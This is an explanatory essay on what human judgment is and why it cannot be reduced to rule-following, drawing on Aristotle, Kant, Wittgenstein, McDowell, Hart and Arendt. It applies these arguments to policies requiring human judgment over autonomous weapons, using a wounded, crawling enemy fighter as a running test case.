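# What human judgment is, and why its definition matters for deciding when humans keep control of autonomous systems

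## What does "judgment" mean, and what are its five parts?

Human judgment is the ability to assess a situation and reach a conclusion about it where no rule settles the answer. A doctor uses it on a patient whose symptoms fit two illnesses, and an engineer uses it on a bridge that the manuals don't cover. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what it consists of and whether it could be written out as instructions. Psychologists study when it works and when it misleads people. Military writers want officers to have it for when plans fail, and for more than a decade governments have used the phrase "human judgment" in policies on weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Those policies require human judgment but barely define it, so the philosophical question of what it is now has practical consequences.

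### Three senses of one word

In ordinary English, "judgment" can mean a mental act, such as a doctor weighing up symptoms. It can also mean the resulting conclusion, as in "my judgment is that this is pneumonia". And it can mean an ability that people have more or less of, as when a head of department complains of a junior colleague's poor judgment.

The philosopher Davis (2011), in *A Plea for Judgment*, is mostly interested in judgment as an ability, which Davis describes as a disposition to act as competent members of a discipline act. Davis distinguishes a person's overall judgment in a field from the particular judgments that person makes. People with good overall judgment can still disagree or be wrong. Two structural engineers may recommend different designs for the same skyscraper without either having made a mistake, and skilled people sometimes reach conclusions that are plainly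 wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. The fire went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. That was a bad judgment in the sense of a conclusion, but a single case is weak evidence about Ramos's ability.

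Better evidence of good judgment comes from many cases. Davis points out that chess players and weather forecasters have records anyone can check. In mathematics or medicine, outsiders mostly cannot tell good work from bad, so they rely on the person's background, such as a degree or years in the field. For an engineer who vouches for a bridge, that background includes whether the engineer has crawled among its girders. Good judgment is also specific to a field. Davis claims to be a good judge of philosophical arguments but a much worse judge of airfoil design than Davis's son. On this view, it makes little sense to say someone has good judgment without naming the field.

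### Judgment and decision

People also confuse judgment with decision. Someone who says that a manager showed bad judgment usually means that the manager did something that turned out badly. In *The Role of Judgment (Part 1)*, written for Army readers, Walker and Bonnot (2017) define a judgment as an informed opinion about a situation and a decision as a choice among options.

In their example, one of the two, as a new second lieutenant, had the extra duty of looking after the company's field sanitation kit. The lieutenant checked every item against the supply sergeant's list, found them all, read the field manual and concluded that the kit was ready. At the inspection, somebody tipped over the hand sprayer and dirty fluid ran out. By their definitions, the judgment was "this kit is in order", and the decision was to stop at the inventory. The judgment went wrong before the decision did,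 because the lieutenant had answered the easy question of whether everything was there instead of the harder one of whether everything was fit to use.

Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, defines judgment more broadly, to include both forming opinions and making decisions. His definition, which appears in London Business School's *improving judgement in six steps*, came out of interviews with more than 800 people in over 20 countries. The broad definition does little harm when one person does both, but it causes confusion when different parties do them. A radiologist may assess a scan and leave the surgeon to decide whether to operate. Software may label a figure on a screen as an enemy fighter and leave an officer to decide whether to fire. If the officer knows nothing about the figure except the label, a human has made the decision, but it is hard to identify a human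 who made the assessment.

### The five parts

One way to explain the ability to judge is to list its parts. Knowledge, experience, reflection, intent and instinct are five that cover most of what writers on the subject mention.

Knowledge is what a person knows about the subject, including facts and rules that a book can hold. Experience comes from handling real cases and seeing how they turned out. Davis thinks the difference between the two explains why engineering students need teachers and laboratories as well as textbooks. Someone who knows everything that engineers know but has no engineering judgment is a useful resource, like a reference book, but cannot be a competent engineer.

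Instinct is a fast response that a person reaches without conscious steps. Biologists tend to reserve the word for inborn behaviour, but writers on judgment use it more widely. Walker and Bonnot treat "instinct", "hunch" and "gut reaction" as everyday names for quick recognition that draws on memory. A November 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, distinguishes evolved intuition from expert intuition, which develops through experience and feedback. Instinct in the five-part list includes both kinds.

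Reflection means deliberately examining one's own first response. A person can do this before acting, while acting, or afterwards, by going back over a case to learn from it. An essay in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Reclaiming Judgment* series puts the most weight on reflecting afterwards, on the grounds that intuition matters little if it does not accumulate.

Intent is the purpose for which a person acts. In the five-part list, it means the intent of the person judging. The word can mislead in military writing because soldiers also talk about reading other people's intent, as Ramos does when describing a figure in a second-storey window who may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

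All five parts of judgment are used in ordinary work. Suppose a 70-year-old patient comes to an emergency department at two in the morning with abdominal pain. The blood tests are normal, there is no fever, the pain seems to be easing, and the patient wants to go home. The doctor cannot settle whether that is safe by following a checklist.

The doctor's knowledge includes the fact that older people can have a serious abdominal illness with normal blood tests and no fever. Experience adds memories of patients of about this age who looked well at midnight and were on an operating table by noon. Instinct, here of the trained kind, is the unease the doctor felt on walking into the cubicle, before working any of this out. Only later does the doctor realise that it came from seeing the patient lie very still, as people often do when movement hurts. Reflection is asking whether the worry comes from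 this patient or from one last month whose illness the department missed, and whether the temptation to discharge comes from the evidence or from the full ward and the end of a long shift. The doctor then goes back to the bedside with another question and learns that the patient took a strong painkiller before setting off, so the easing of the pain is much less reassuring than it was.

Intent affects the whole process. The doctor's purpose is to get the patient safely through the illness, so it matters that the patient lives alone and forty minutes away. The resulting judgment is something like "probably nothing serious, but I cannot rule out a condition that needs surgery". The decision is to keep the patient until morning and examine them again. A doctor whose purpose was to free beds could agree with the whole assessment and still send the patient home.

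### Where the list comes from

The five-part list summarizes several overlapping definitions of judgment. No single philosopher, psychologist or military manual appears to have defined judgment in these five words.

Of the five parts, knowledge and experience have the widest support. Likierman's definition names both, along with "personal qualities". Instinct is nearly as common. In a passage quoted in Compliance Podcast Network's *Elements of Good Judgment*, Likierman reports that some experts define judgment as an acquired instinct that somehow combines deep experience with analytic skill unconsciously. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, also speaks of instinct in Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026), describing an instinct for how fast a situation can deteriorate and how quickly a leader's understanding of it can drift from reality.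 Macaskill worries that when people with that knowledge and experience retire, "that judgment leaves with them". Macaskill was not offering a definition, but these remarks include three of the five parts: knowledge, experience and instinct.

The idea of reflection comes from writers who think quick recognition needs a check. Walker and Bonnot build their account from intuitive and deliberate thinking, which roughly correspond to instinct and reflection.

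Intent has the weakest claim to be one of the five parts, because none of these definitions names it. The closest ideas are Likierman's framework, which is meant to help people achieve their aims, and the military practice of telling subordinates the purpose of an operation so that they can adapt when the plan fails. Some of the same writers also include character or ethics, neither of which is among the five. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that good judgment comes from good character and the virtues as well as from trained intuition and experience. Davis argues that nobody has good judgment in a discipline without its ethics. The composite either treats character as part of intent or drops it, and these are quite different choices, since a person can pursue a bad purpose with great skill.

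### Autonomous systems and the loop

Wood and Rebera define an autonomous system as one that can, without a person giving input or supervising at the time, carry out core tasks that normally require human judgment. Their definition depends on the meaning of "judgment", so anyone unsure what judgment is will also be unsure which machines count as autonomous.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is close to the US Department of Defense's definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes as the most commonly cited. No definition is universally accepted, and most specialists treat autonomy as a matter of degree. For example, a drone may fly itself and recognise vehicles but leave the attack to its operator. Under the Department's definition, a person still activates the weapon in a particular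 place and for a particular length of time, and may use a good deal of judgment in doing so. Ramos instead defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without direct human authorization.

Engineers and lawyers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. The philosopher Vincent Müller sets out the usual scheme in *Τι είναι τα «δολοφονικά ρομπότ»;* (2026), an interview about "killer robots" in the Greek newspaper To Vima. With a human in the loop, a person approves every target before the strike. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can cancel the action. With a human out of the loop, the system finds and attacks targets without human intervention.

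Müller gives the example of defending warships against missiles. Ships have long carried systems that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down automatically. A human in the loop is unrealistic because nobody could take in the situation and approve each shot in the time available. At most, a person can be on the loop, able to cancel in the rare case of a technical fault.

The effect of the position is easiest to see when the software makes a mistake. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an object-recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same software is part of an autonomous weapon, the error may lead to an attack, perhaps too far away for anyone to call it off.

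But a human in the loop is not always useful. Wood and Rebera list several ways people can fail. They may not understand the system, may be unable to follow all of its steps, or may be too slow, as in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell faster than any person can react. They may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. An operator who approves every suggestion by reflex is not exercising judgment, even though they are in the loop.

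### What the policies ask for

Two rules of the law of war come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires those who fight to attack only military targets, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Writers sometimes use "proportionality" more loosely than the law does, as when a September 2026 article in War Room glosses it as "morally appropriate levels of force". Applying either rule takes judgment. Ramos describes a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and somebody has to assess which it is before applying distinction. Proportionality has no set figure for how much harm is excessive.

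Such cases help to explain why the policies ask for human judgment over force. The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of it, but its directive does not specify what level is appropriate (*Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020). American diplomats have also argued that automation can be a way of implementing judgment. According to Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, both of the main international processes, the talks under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons and a series of summits on responsible military AI, also call for human judgment. Davidovic argues that some AI agents, which interpret battlefield data and choose for themselves what to look for next, would leave the humans around them with no real judgment, even if those humans still gave the final order.

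Policies that demand human judgment over force need a test for it, because very different decisions could qualify. An officer may approve a target after looking at a screen for a few seconds. Another may have chosen that morning the area and hours in which a weapon can search for targets. Years earlier, an engineer decided what the weapon would treat as a target. Each of them has judged something, and someone has to decide which of them, if any, has exercised the judgment the policies demand.

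## Why can judgment not be reduced to following rules?

If someone could write good judgment out as a complete set of rules, an inspector could easily test it by comparing each decision with the rules, and it would hardly matter whether a person or a machine had applied them. Rule-following here means reaching a result by applying a general instruction stated in advance. Philosophers have offered four main arguments that judgment is more than this. People often treat them as one argument, that "rules run out", but they support different conclusions, and two of them apply to simple arithmetic as much as to war.

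We can test them all with the rule against attacking a person who is out of the fight. Suppose a patrol has just won a short firefight. Thirty metres away, an enemy fighter with a bad leg wound is crawling. His rifle lies in front of him, and a few metres beyond it is a low wall that would give him cover. A soldier is aiming at him and has a few seconds to decide whether the rule protects him.

Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) makes the rule more exact. A person is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) if the enemy has captured them, if they clearly express an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left them unable to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. This settles the case of an unconscious man, but if a wounded man is crawling towards a rifle, a soldier still has to decide whether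 he can defend himself and whether the crawling is a hostile act.

### The regress

A second rule about how to apply the first invites a third, and Kant saw that the series has to stop somewhere. The argument opens *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant means by judgment the power to tell whether a particular case falls under a given rule, which is narrower than the everyday sense. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, extended the argument to intelligent action of every kind. Put together, it goes like this:

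1. To apply a rule, a person has to tell whether the case in hand falls under it.
2. If a further rule guides that step, the person has to apply the further rule too, and premise 1 holds again.
3. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules before acting.
4. So anyone who does apply a rule takes at least one step that no rule guides.

Kant concluded that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still fail to see whether one fits a particular case. Kant thought some of these people lack the natural gift, while others have not had enough examples and practice. In a footnote he calls the lack of the gift stupidity and holds that nothing can cure it. The regress doesn't support that claim, because it shows only that rules alone cannot teach someone to apply rules.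 Practice and correction might still do so.

Ryle imagines a clever chess player who passes on every rule and tactical maxim they can think of to a stupid opponent. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because at the critical moment the right maxim does not come to mind, or it does and the opponent can't see how to use it. Ryle argues that adding rules that good players know only implicitly would not solve the problem, since a fool could have those too and misapply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, by Julia Tanney, makes the same objection to recent theories in which rules work through a preconscious mental mechanism. The mechanism would still have to apply the rules correctly, and the theories were supposed to explain how anyone does that.

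Ryle argues that the skill comes first and the rules are a later summary of it for beginners: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." People acquire the skill through training, which Ryle distinguishes from drill. Recruits can be drilled to slope arms without thinking, but when they are trained to shoot and read maps, they also learn what a mistake is and how to correct one. The soldier watching the crawling man needs training, and being able to recite Article 41 is poor evidence of it.

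The argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions to guide them (Hertzberg, 2023, *Acting Automatically*). The unguided step may be a trained response, like braking at a red light, so it need not be mysterious.

The regress also does not show that a machine cannot apply a rule, since a computer executes rules without interpreting them. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) gives the example "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right." The machine needs no second rule about how to read this one, because engineers have built it so that one state causes the next. It could carry out "if the man is out of the fight, hold fire" in the same way, provided that some input had already marked him as out of the fight. The difficulty lies in producing that input, and the regress does not explain why this is hard, because it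 applies equally to easy rules, such as stopping at a stop sign.

### The pupil who writes 1004

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein starts from a very simple rule. A teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on orders such as "+2" and tests the pupil's work up to 1000. When asked to continue, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil is baffled and replies that this is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an instruction to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

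The teacher never thought about the step from 1000 to 1002, or about the one from 1866 to 1868, so saying that the teacher meant 1002 all along does not explain what makes 1002 correct. Any finite run of examples fits more than one rule, as the even numbers up to 1000 fit both the teacher's and the pupil's. Any further explanation only adds words and examples, which the pupil can again take in more than one way. So examples and explanations do not by themselves fix what counts as following the rule.

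Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a much wider doubt. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Everything the person has done so far fits both functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* summarises the sceptic's conclusion as the claim that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life fixes what the speaker means. Kripke's solution relies on agreement instead of such a fact. Other people count a speaker as meaning addition as long as the speaker's answers match theirs. Kripke warned that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and that Wittgenstein might well not have approved of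 the wording.

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) reads the example differently. He agrees that we can be confident a competent adult will not write 1004. But he thinks this confidence rests on shared training and a shared sense of what is similar to what, not on a hidden mechanism in the person's head that produces the right answers. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) explains how this answers Kripke. The sceptic assumes that grasping a rule always means interpreting bare marks, as an outsider would have to, but people who take part in the practice of adding can simply know which rule someone is following. The text favours McDowell here, because Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding and adds that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is *not* an *interpretation*".

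Ginsborg doubts both readings, because the person in the story is a pupil, and pupils cannot be applying a rule they are still learning. Ginsborg holds that seeing that 1002 fits with what came before is more basic than grasping the rule "add 2", and helps explain how anyone comes to grasp it.

Suppose the soldier has got every training exercise right for a year, with exercises featuring prisoners, unconscious men and men with their hands up. That record fits both the rule the army means and the rule "spare anyone who is captured, has his hands up or has stopped moving". The two rules give different answers only when a wounded man starts to crawl. If McDowell is right, instructors who share the soldier's training can still know which rule the soldier has learned. But their knowledge depends on the practice they share, and an army with different habits could apply the same words differently.

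Like the regress, this argument doesn't single out judgment, because it also applies to "add 2", which a pocket calculator can do. But it does limit what the calculator's success shows. Wittgenstein remarks that the parts of a real machine can bend, break off or melt, so what the machine happens to do cannot be what makes an answer correct. A calculator that printed 1004 when adding 2 to 1000 would be faulty only because people already have a practice of adding that makes 1004 the wrong answer.

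### Cases that nobody foresaw

The third argument is the usual complaint about rules, and it does separate hard cases from easy ones. Aristotle makes it about law in book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but human conduct is too irregular for every general statement about it to be correct, so lawgivers write laws for the usual case. When a law gets an unusual case wrong, the fault lies in the nature of human conduct, not in the law or the lawgiver. Equity corrects the law by having a judge decide as the lawgiver would have if present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone.

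The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the argument its standard modern example in 1958. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he traced this to two handicaps that all legislators share. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are unsettled too. For example, nobody has to choose between quiet in the park and children's enjoyment until someone brings in an electric toy car.

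Rule-makers are finite and their words are general, while situations vary without limit, so some cases will arise that a rule does not settle or settles badly. Hart's toy car is a case of the first kind, because it is unclear whether the rule applies at all. In Aristotle's cases, the rule clearly applies but gives the wrong result. Lon Fuller's reply to Hart offers another case of this second kind, in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so to doubt that the rule forbids it, one has to think about the rule's purpose.

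The crawling man is a penumbra case because it is doubtful whether "unable to defend himself" describes him until he reaches the rifle. A man with two broken legs who is directing mortar fire at the patrol by radio would be a case of Aristotle's kind. A bare rule against attacking the helpless would absurdly protect him.

Rules can improve as their writers foresee more cases. The lawyers did foresee the man with the radio, and the clause about hostile acts covers him. But each repair adds another general term, and the next wounded man with a radio may be calling for a medic. Rule-makers can also choose a blunt rule and accept its mistakes. "Never fire at anyone who has already been hit" would be easy to follow, but it would get soldiers killed. The argument does not show how often unforeseen cases arise. A rulebook may cover nearly everything that happens inside a fenced warehouse, while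 on a battlefield the enemy looks for situations the rulebook missed.

### What a kind person knows

Perhaps the trouble is only that the rule-makers are short of time and foresight. McDowell argues that it goes deeper. People who have a virtue such as kindness can tell reliably what a situation calls for, and McDowell counts this as knowledge. One might then picture that knowledge as a store of general principles. A kind person would combine a principle with the facts of the case and deduce what to do. McDowell's argument against the picture is short:

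1. If a set of rules captured what a good person knows, applying the rules mechanically would never give results that struck that person as wrong.
2. However subtle and thoughtful the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically does strike the person as wrong, and not because the person has changed their mind.
3. So no set of rules captures what a good person knows.

According to this thesis, such knowledge is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody could write it out in full as a set of rules. McDowell takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought that general statements about conduct hold only for the most part. Aristotle used the name "practical wisdom" for the developed ability to see what a particular situation requires.

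The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which McDowell does not prove. He appeals to how implausible the alternative looks "to an unprejudiced eye" and then attacks the prejudice, the belief that acting rationally must mean acting on a principle that somebody could state. He uses the example of Wittgenstein's pupil to argue that if even "add 2" depends on a shared sense of what counts as the same, a moral assessment is no less rational for depending on it too. People who disagree over a hard case often end up insisting "You simply aren't seeing it", but McDowell thinks they may still be giving reasons. A new description of the case can persuade someone without proving anything.

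On McDowell's account, rules leave out the ability to see which fact matters in a particular situation. Suppose someone skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. A concern for friends and an awareness that this friend needs comfort are enough to explain the action, but the same person also had other concerns and knew other facts. They acted on this concern because they saw the friend's trouble as the fact that mattered. A ranking of concerns fixed in advance would also settle which one to act on, but if McDowell is right, nobody can write a ranking that covers every predicament.

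Two soldiers may likewise agree on Article 41 and on every detail of the scene in front of them, yet one sees a helpless man dragging himself along and the other sees a hand going towards a weapon. Neither is missing a fact or a rule. McDowell adds that, for a good person, the decisive fact silences the others rather than outweighing them. A soldier who sees that the man is helpless does not weigh the military value of one fewer enemy against the man's life, because that value no longer counts.

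A critic can fairly reply that when a code's result seems wrong to us, our reaction may be mistaken. Moral reformers have often defended a principle against what seemed obvious to nearly everyone. McDowell's argument assumes that a code should be judged by the good person's reactions, so it will not persuade anyone who trusts a principle more than reactions.

Siegel (2002), in *Rationality And Judgment*, accepts the regress and agrees that people can judge well without consulting rules, but objects to the philosopher Harold Brown's definition of judgment as the ability to reach a reasonable decision without following rules. Siegel asks how anyone could tell a good judgment from a bad one on that definition, since doing so requires criteria. A reason that is good in one case must be good in every relevantly similar case, and that consistency is itself a matter of rules, such as the rule that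 like cases get like treatment. If one soldier was right to hold fire and the other wrong to shoot, something about the scene must make it so, and the same would hold in any relevantly similar scene.

Siegel is right that judgments must be justified by reasons, and that anyone who makes one must judge the same way in the same circumstances. But the rules that follow from this give little guidance. Applying "treat like cases alike" to a man crawling towards a rifle requires deciding whether he is more like an unconscious man or a man taking aim, and that decision itself takes judgment. Siegel does not claim that rules will resolve every case, so the disagreement with McDowell is smaller than it looks. Rules can help people criticise a judgment afterwards even when no rule could have produced it.

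### Following the laws of war

Schieman applies these arguments to a practical proposal by Ronald Arkin, who argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do, because robots would not be angry or afraid. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which some soldiers back from Iraq took a permissive view of abuse and torture. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, grants that soldiers often break the law but points out that they nearly always understand what it requires. Schieman sees three obstacles to a machine achieving that understanding.

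Some laws require, some forbid and some merely permit, and they range from the very specific to the very general. A computer command is as specific as a rule can be, which is why an operating system may need around 100 million of them. Moral rules, such as the one against harming people, are few and apply almost anywhere. Most laws fall somewhere in between. The soldier facing the crawling man is forbidden to attack the helpless, permitted to fire in self-defence and required to care for the wounded.

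The second difficulty is that the meanings of words shift. Article 57 of the same Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid losses of civilian lives in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing. What counts as reasonable also depends on social norms, so it may vary between communities. As a parent, Schieman runs into the same problem. "Don't hit people" means something closer to "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and even that needs more exceptions. Changing the exception to "unless it is strictly necessary" leaves the rule vague, because "strictly necessary" is itself vague. The phrase "out of the fight" has the same problem.

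Schieman calls the third difficulty global reasoning. People seldom apply one law by itself, because they have to reconcile it with other laws, past cases and local orders, and work out how all of these apply to the situation. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously". Lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could guess from the words alone. Rules can also conflict. The first Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross. But in counter-insurgency wars, local rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The law against feigning injury in order to kill also matters in the case of the crawling man. It is one reason soldiers can usually trust a wound when they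 see one, though it does not show whether this man is pretending.

### Does a machine need to follow the law, or only comply with it?

Schieman raises the strongest objection to this case and has some sympathy with it. The objection is that commanders want machines that act as the law requires, and if a weapon does that, it hardly matters whether it understands any rules. The three difficulties would then concern a task the weapon never has to perform. Current AI makes the objection more pressing, because engineers can train a system on examples of lawful conduct without writing the law into it.

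Schieman's first answer is that complying with a rule is different from following it. Someone who types with shoes on complies with an imaginary rule that requires shoes at the keyboard, but the rule has no influence on what they do. In an account that Schieman takes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, following a rule involves accepting it and acting as one does because one accepts it. The distinction is sound, and it matters to criminal courts when they ask what a defendant intended. By itself, though, it would matter little to the wounded man, who survives if the machine spares him, whether or not it has a reason for doing so.

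The second answer is better. A machine that learned from lawful examples would at best learn an approximation of the law. It might learn "do not target civilians, other things being equal", when the law against deliberately targeting civilians has no such qualification. Because nobody can see how the trained system reaches its outputs, nobody could be sure which rule it had learned. Schieman adds a third answer, that such systems cope badly with cases unlike their training data. This answer has held up the worst, since later models have solved problems that nobody had solved before, though a model that proves theorems may still misread a muddy figure on a thermal camera.

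A clean record does not settle what the machine has learned, just as it did not with the pupil who was right up to 1000. The same is true of soldiers, since nobody can look inside their heads either, but a commander has more evidence about a soldier than a clean record. The two share much the same idea of what a helpless person looks like, and the commander can describe a man crawling towards a rifle, ask what the soldier would do, and argue about the answer. Anyone who relies on a machine to comply needs similar grounds for expecting it to keep complying when it first meets such a man.

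## What do philosophers say judgment is?

The arguments against reducing judgment to rules leave open what judgment is. Aristotle, Kant, Hannah Arendt and Harold Brown all tried to answer that, starting from different problems. Aristotle wanted to know what sort of person lives well. Kant asked what a mind must be able to do to know anything. Arendt asked how someone can tell right from wrong when nearly everyone around them has it wrong, and Brown asked how a belief can be rational when no rule leads to it.

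### Aristotle and the experienced eye

In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates practical wisdom from science and art. Science deals with things that cannot be otherwise, such as the angles of a triangle, so nobody deliberates about them. Art, in his sense, is skill in making things, such as buildings. Practical wisdom is a reasoned capacity to act well where human good is at stake. He thinks a deliberate mistake is worse than an accidental one in conduct but better in art, since a sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose could have carved it properly.

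General knowledge is not enough for action, because action takes place in a particular situation. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy has a better chance. It is best to have both general and particular knowledge, but anyone who can have only one should prefer the particular. People can also go wrong at either level, by not knowing that all heavy water is bad or by not knowing that the water in front of them is heavy.

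This explains why the young can be good at geometry but not wise. Mathematical objects are abstractions, and a clever boy can grasp them fully. Particulars become familiar only through experience, which takes years. Aristotle therefore advises people to take the unproved opinions of the old and experienced as seriously as proofs, because experience "has given them an eye". He compares the last step, recognising what kind of situation this is, to seeing that a figure is a triangle.

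Aristotle thinks people should deliberate slowly and act quickly once they have finished, so he doesn't treat good judgment as a quick reaction. He also considers guessing well a different talent. Deliberation can take too long, and excellent deliberation gets the aim, the method and the timing right. Wood and Rebera, who build on Aristotle, give deliberation a smaller role. They think a virtuous and experienced person usually just sees what to do, and needs to work it out by rules only in exceptional cases.

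Aristotle claims that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He uses "cleverness" to mean the ability to reach a goal, whether the goal is good or bad. Good character gives a person the right goals, and practical wisdom enables them to work out how to reach them. Bad character also distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at. For example, an official with a taste for luxury might become convinced that a bribe is only a gift.

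An obvious counterexample is a surgeon who is cruel at home but excellent at surgery. Aristotle could accept the surgeon's skill and still deny that the surgeon has practical wisdom, which he defines as the ability to deliberate about a good life as a whole. This is broader than the judgment of an engineer or a doctor, which Davis ties to one field. Practical wisdom also includes deciding and prescribing what to do. Aristotle has a separate word, translated as "understanding", for the ability to assess a practical question without deciding what to do.

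### Kant: starting from the concept or from the case

Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* defines judgment only as the power to tell whether a case falls under a given rule. His *Critique of Judgement* (1790) defines it more broadly, as the power to think of a particular thing as falling under something universal, such as a concept, rule or law. Kant then divides judgment by whether the person starts with the universal or with only the particular.

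In determining judgment ("determinant" in older translations), the person already has the universal and brings the case under it, as when a doctor who knows measles recognises it in a child with a rash. In reflecting judgment, the person has only the case and must look for a universal that fits. In 1981, doctors in Los Angeles reported five previously healthy young men with a pneumonia that normally attacks people whose immune systems have failed. No known illness explained the group, so the doctors had to treat the five as instances of something no one could yet identify, which turned out to be AIDS.

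Reflecting judgment needs guidance, because otherwise any grouping of cases would be as good as any other. Kant argues that this guidance cannot come from experience, because people need it to organise their experience. His solution is that investigators proceed as if nature's many particular laws formed a system that a human mind could follow. This principle guides their search but does not prove that nature is so orderly. It is one reason the new book could treat judgment as a mental power in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, the first *Critique* had not done so.

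Judgments of beauty are also reflecting. No rule proves that a wild flower is beautiful, yet people who call it beautiful expect others to agree. To explain this expectation, Kant describes a sense that people share, and in section 40 he digresses to give three maxims of ordinary human understanding:

1. Think for yourself.
2. Put yourself, in thought, in the place of everyone else.
3. Think consistently.

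The first maxim guards against prejudice, by which Kant means letting other people do one's thinking. The second guards against narrowness, and even a person of modest gifts can follow it by setting aside whatever is peculiar to their own position. Kant thinks the third is the hardest, because people achieve it only by practising the other two until they become a habit. He assigns the first maxim to the understanding, the second to judgment, and the third to reason.

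### Arendt on thinking from other people's standpoints

The political thinker Hannah Arendt built an account of political judgment on that digression. She died in December 1975, before she could write her planned volume on judgment. The fullest version of her account is in her notes for a 1970 course, published as *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy* (1982).

Arendt holds that a person reaches judgments by imagining how a matter looks from other positions, which she calls training the imagination "to go visiting". This differs from deduction, which applies a general truth to a case, and from induction, which generalises from many cases. She also warns against confusing this imaginative exercise with empathy, because simply adopting what other people think would mean exchanging one's own prejudices for theirs. The person judging asks how things would look to them if they stood where someone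 else stands, and still makes up their own mind. Doing this from many positions makes a person impartial without a higher authority having to settle the matter.

Arendt took Kant's idea of judgment further than he did. She notes that he left questions of right and wrong to reason and limited judgment to matters such as beauty. She also accepts that this kind of judgment does not tell anyone how to act. Kant, her main example, admired the French Revolution from a distance while holding that revolution is always unjust. An impartial spectator may therefore judge a situation very well without deciding what to do, whereas Aristotle's wise person both judges well and decides.

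### What Arendt concluded from Eichmann

Arendt's interest in judgment came largely from the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi lieutenant colonel who ran the logistics of the Holocaust. She reported on it from Jerusalem in 1961 and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* two years later. She concluded that Eichmann was thoughtless, rather than stupid or a monster, meaning that he was almost unable to look at anything from another person's point of view. Roger Berkowitz, reviewing the debate in The American Interest (2014), gives her best example. Eichmann still maintained at his trial that he and the Jews had all been "pulling together" in Vienna, where he stripped Jews of their property and forced them to emigrate.

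Arendt argues in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) that a conscience which only checks conduct against current rules will object at the wrong moment if those rules are criminal. Courts expect soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that stands out from ordinary orders as if it carried a black flag. But in Hitler's Germany the law itself commanded murder. Eichmann had decided to be a law-abiding citizen, so what stood out to him as unlawful were Himmler's orders of autumn 1944 to stop the deportations and dismantle the death factories.

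Arendt noticed something similar in people who were not Nazis. In her experience, respectable people with firm moral standards were the first to give in, and they easily exchanged one set of standards for another. Those who refused to take part asked whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, and decided that they could not. They had no better set of rules than the others, and no special education or intelligence was needed. Refusing required only a habit of talking things over with oneself, which Arendt calls thinking.

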